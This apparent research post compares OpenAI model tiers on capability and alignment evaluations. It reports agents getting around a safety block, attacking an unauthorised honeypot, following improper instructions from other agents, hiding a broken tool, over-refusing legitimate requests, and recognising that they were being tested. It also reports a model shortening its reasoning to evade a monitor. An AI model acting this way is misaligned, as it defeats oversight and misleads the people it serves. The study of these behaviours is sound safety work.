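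The tiers' scores are far apart in cybersecurity and much closer in biology, probably in part because the biology tests use separate questions, while a working exploit takes many dependent steps, which magnify small differences in reliability. The order of Astra and Sol on the protocol test means little, because Astra refused more of the biology questions than earlier models had. Counting refusals as successes raises Astra's score to 45.4%, which is an upper limit on what it could do.

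Older tests can hide the difference. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7%, but OpenAI suspects that models may have seen some of those flaws in training. On the version with recently disclosed flaws, Sol scored 5.5%.

OpenAI added protections for Astra that it did not consider necessary for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encrypted copies of the model, stricter isolation and an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's work with tools, including work for outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power.

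Access to Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol differs less than their ratings might suggest. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got Astra first and that paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it within days. According to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*, Plus subscribers could use both models in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the end of September. However, the public version of Astra has its cyber safeguards on. OpenAI lets approved security workers use versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna that refuse fewer cyber requests, but only for authorised defence.

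### Misbehaviour across the tiers

OpenAI's alignment tests put an agent in situations where it could easily overstep its instructions. In one, a second model has just blocked a command as unsafe, and OpenAI checks whether the agent tries to get around the block. In another, the agent faces an extremely hard security challenge, but an easier system nearby, which it has no permission to attack, also holds an answer. OpenAI calls the easier system a honeypot.

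A third test gives the agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent can reach only a stored message board, where what appear to be other agents encourage it to do things such as disclose private information. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved. The message-board figures cover only runs in which the model found the board, which Luna did in 76% of runs and each of the other models did in at least 96%.

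| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a block | 4.3% | 7.3% | Some attempts, none successful | 0% | 0% |
| Attacked the honeypot | 19.7% | 59.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tried to contact other agents | – | 84% | 0% | 26% | 27% |
| Followed improper instructions | – | 52% | 0% | 11% | 0% |

The cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 generation behaved better than the flagship on the first two tests. Most of the differences have disappeared in the GPT-6 generation, but the middle tier did worst in the last row.

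Another test used realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes such as unauthorised payments more likely. GPT-5.6 Luna caused a harmful outcome in 19.7% of runs, Terra in 13.5% and Sol in 18.8%, so the middle model was the safest of the three. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3.4%. When OpenAI added written rules on when to ask the user for confirmation, the older models' rates fell to between 5.7% and 8.0%, and Astra's fell to 3.0%. The rules thus compensated for much of the difference in training.

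GPT-6 Astra also seems to be more honest than GPT-6 Sol when a tool doesn't work. On tasks that needed web search but had a broken search tool, Astra failed to mention the problem in 1.6% of its answers. GPT-6 Sol's rate would be about 5%, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, 77.8%, was nearly 16 times as high.

Higher-tier models mostly resisted jailbreaks better. Across five categories of attack, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% to 98.3% of attempts, Sol 79.8% to 90.5%, and Luna 73.0% to 89.3%. The exception was cyberattacks, where Luna refused 87.5% and Sol 79.8%. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

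These tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, so OpenAI also replayed tens of thousands of its employees' Codex tasks and had each model write the next turn. A monitoring model graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 level 3 flags in 54,218 tasks (0.063%) and GPT-6 Sol received 42 in 50,319 (0.083%). With so few flags, the difference could be due to chance.

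The models' written reasoning sometimes showed awareness of being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret. This happened in 8.8% of the replayed tasks for Astra, 4.8% for GPT-6 Sol and 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI repeated the comparison without those tasks, and both GPT-6 models still received far fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, this check could not detect awareness that was absent from the written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found signs of test awareness in half of Astra's runs at maximum effort and concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

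In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions that nobody had authorised, according to Mint. The order was the reverse in OpenAI's honeypot test. OpenAI reports that explicitly banning internet access in the instructions reduced such behaviour from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500. Astra also often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the Institute doesn't yet know how far this affected the model's actions. Even so, the Institute's result is a good reason not to treat a score of zero on one developer's test as proof that a model stays within its limits.

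### Factual errors

OpenAI tests for hallucinations using real ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error. It measures how often a model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna made substantially fewer than their predecessors, especially at low effort settings.

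Business Today reports that the error rate at low effort fell further, from 11.4% for GPT-6 Sol to 7.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a reduction of about a third within the same tier.

The test probably makes newer models look somewhat more accurate than they are. OpenAI chose the conversations because earlier models had made mistakes in them, so a new model that was no more accurate overall, but made its mistakes in other conversations, would still score better. The results also don't measure how much each model knows. A short answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so a model can lower its error rate by saying less.

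### Reading a model's reasoning

A developer can watch for misbehaviour by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning. OpenAI measures how well this works by multiplying the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches by the share of innocent behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72.

Measurements published by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025 suggest that a smaller model reasoning at length is easier to monitor than a larger model of equal ability reasoning briefly, though the smaller model needs more computation in total. The GPT-6 results fit this finding, because longer reasoning generally made monitoring more accurate. Astra wrote less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort setting, and sometimes none. Its reasoning was also less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as length increased.

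The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve, without written reasoning, competition problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems before. It also found that Astra wrote in a compressed style with more unclear phrases, though people could still generally follow it.

A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following a rule about their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters or thinking about something else. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 23.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. When told to think about anything but the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the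 right answer, while GPT-6 Sol started on the question, noted that it was breaking the rule and stopped.

OpenAI also told the models to attack the honeypot and mentioned that a monitor was reading their reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some of its attacks. GPT-6 Sol showed no sign of evading the monitor, even when OpenAI told it to. A monitor that also saw the models' actions caught every attack. Neither model could hide a long calculation inside unrelated text, so for now the risk is mainly in tasks that Astra can do with little or no written reasoning.

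### The order at Anthropic

The alignment ranking of Anthropic's small and large models also reversed in less than two months. In October 2025, Anthropic released its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that it misbehaved significantly less often in alignment tests than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic also judged Haiku's dangerous capabilities to be more limited, and released it under less strict safeguards than the other two. In November, Anthropic described the new and larger Claude Opus 4.5 as its most robustly aligned model so far.

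*Canary Tools*, an August 2026 study of eight models, found that their order by safety did not match their order by product tier. Together with the GPT-5.6 results, this makes it hard to defend a general rule that either higher-tier or lower-tier models are safer.

### Graver failures or different training

A larger model could be riskier to release because it is more capable and so may do more damage when it misbehaves, or because its training may have made it misbehave more often.

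The honeypot results for GPT-5.6 show the first effect. Luna attacked in 19.7% of runs and succeeded in 9.9% of runs, so about half of its attacks worked, compared with nearly nine in ten of Sol's, which attacked in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. Sol would have done more harm even if the two had attacked equally often. The same reasoning applies to GPT-6 Astra, which can exploit recent flaws far more often than GPT-6 Sol and can sometimes keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. A developer would be right to require a lower rate of misbehaviour from such a model.

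Capability alone doesn't explain why some models misbehave more often than others. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but never attacked the honeypot. GPT-6.1 Sol is more capable than GPT-6 Sol, but its rate of trying to get around warnings was 41 percentage points lower. That drop within the Sol tier is about seven times the remaining gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have changed Sol's size between versions, but training seems the more likely cause.

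OpenAI states that GPT-6 Sol and Luna used the same types of data and training as Astra. The three models may still have had different amounts of each, and a method such as deliberative alignment may not work equally well in every tier. Differences in training and capability can also interact, since a capable model will notice workarounds that a weaker one would miss. GPT-5.6 Luna may have attacked the honeypot less often partly because it was worse at finding a way in.

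The reported trade-off between persistence and staying within scope, along with poorer performance than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, suggests that training was one reason OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may also have held the model to a stricter standard because of its capabilities. Publishing both GPT-6.1 models' results on the same tests, with attempts and successes counted separately, would show how much each reason contributed.
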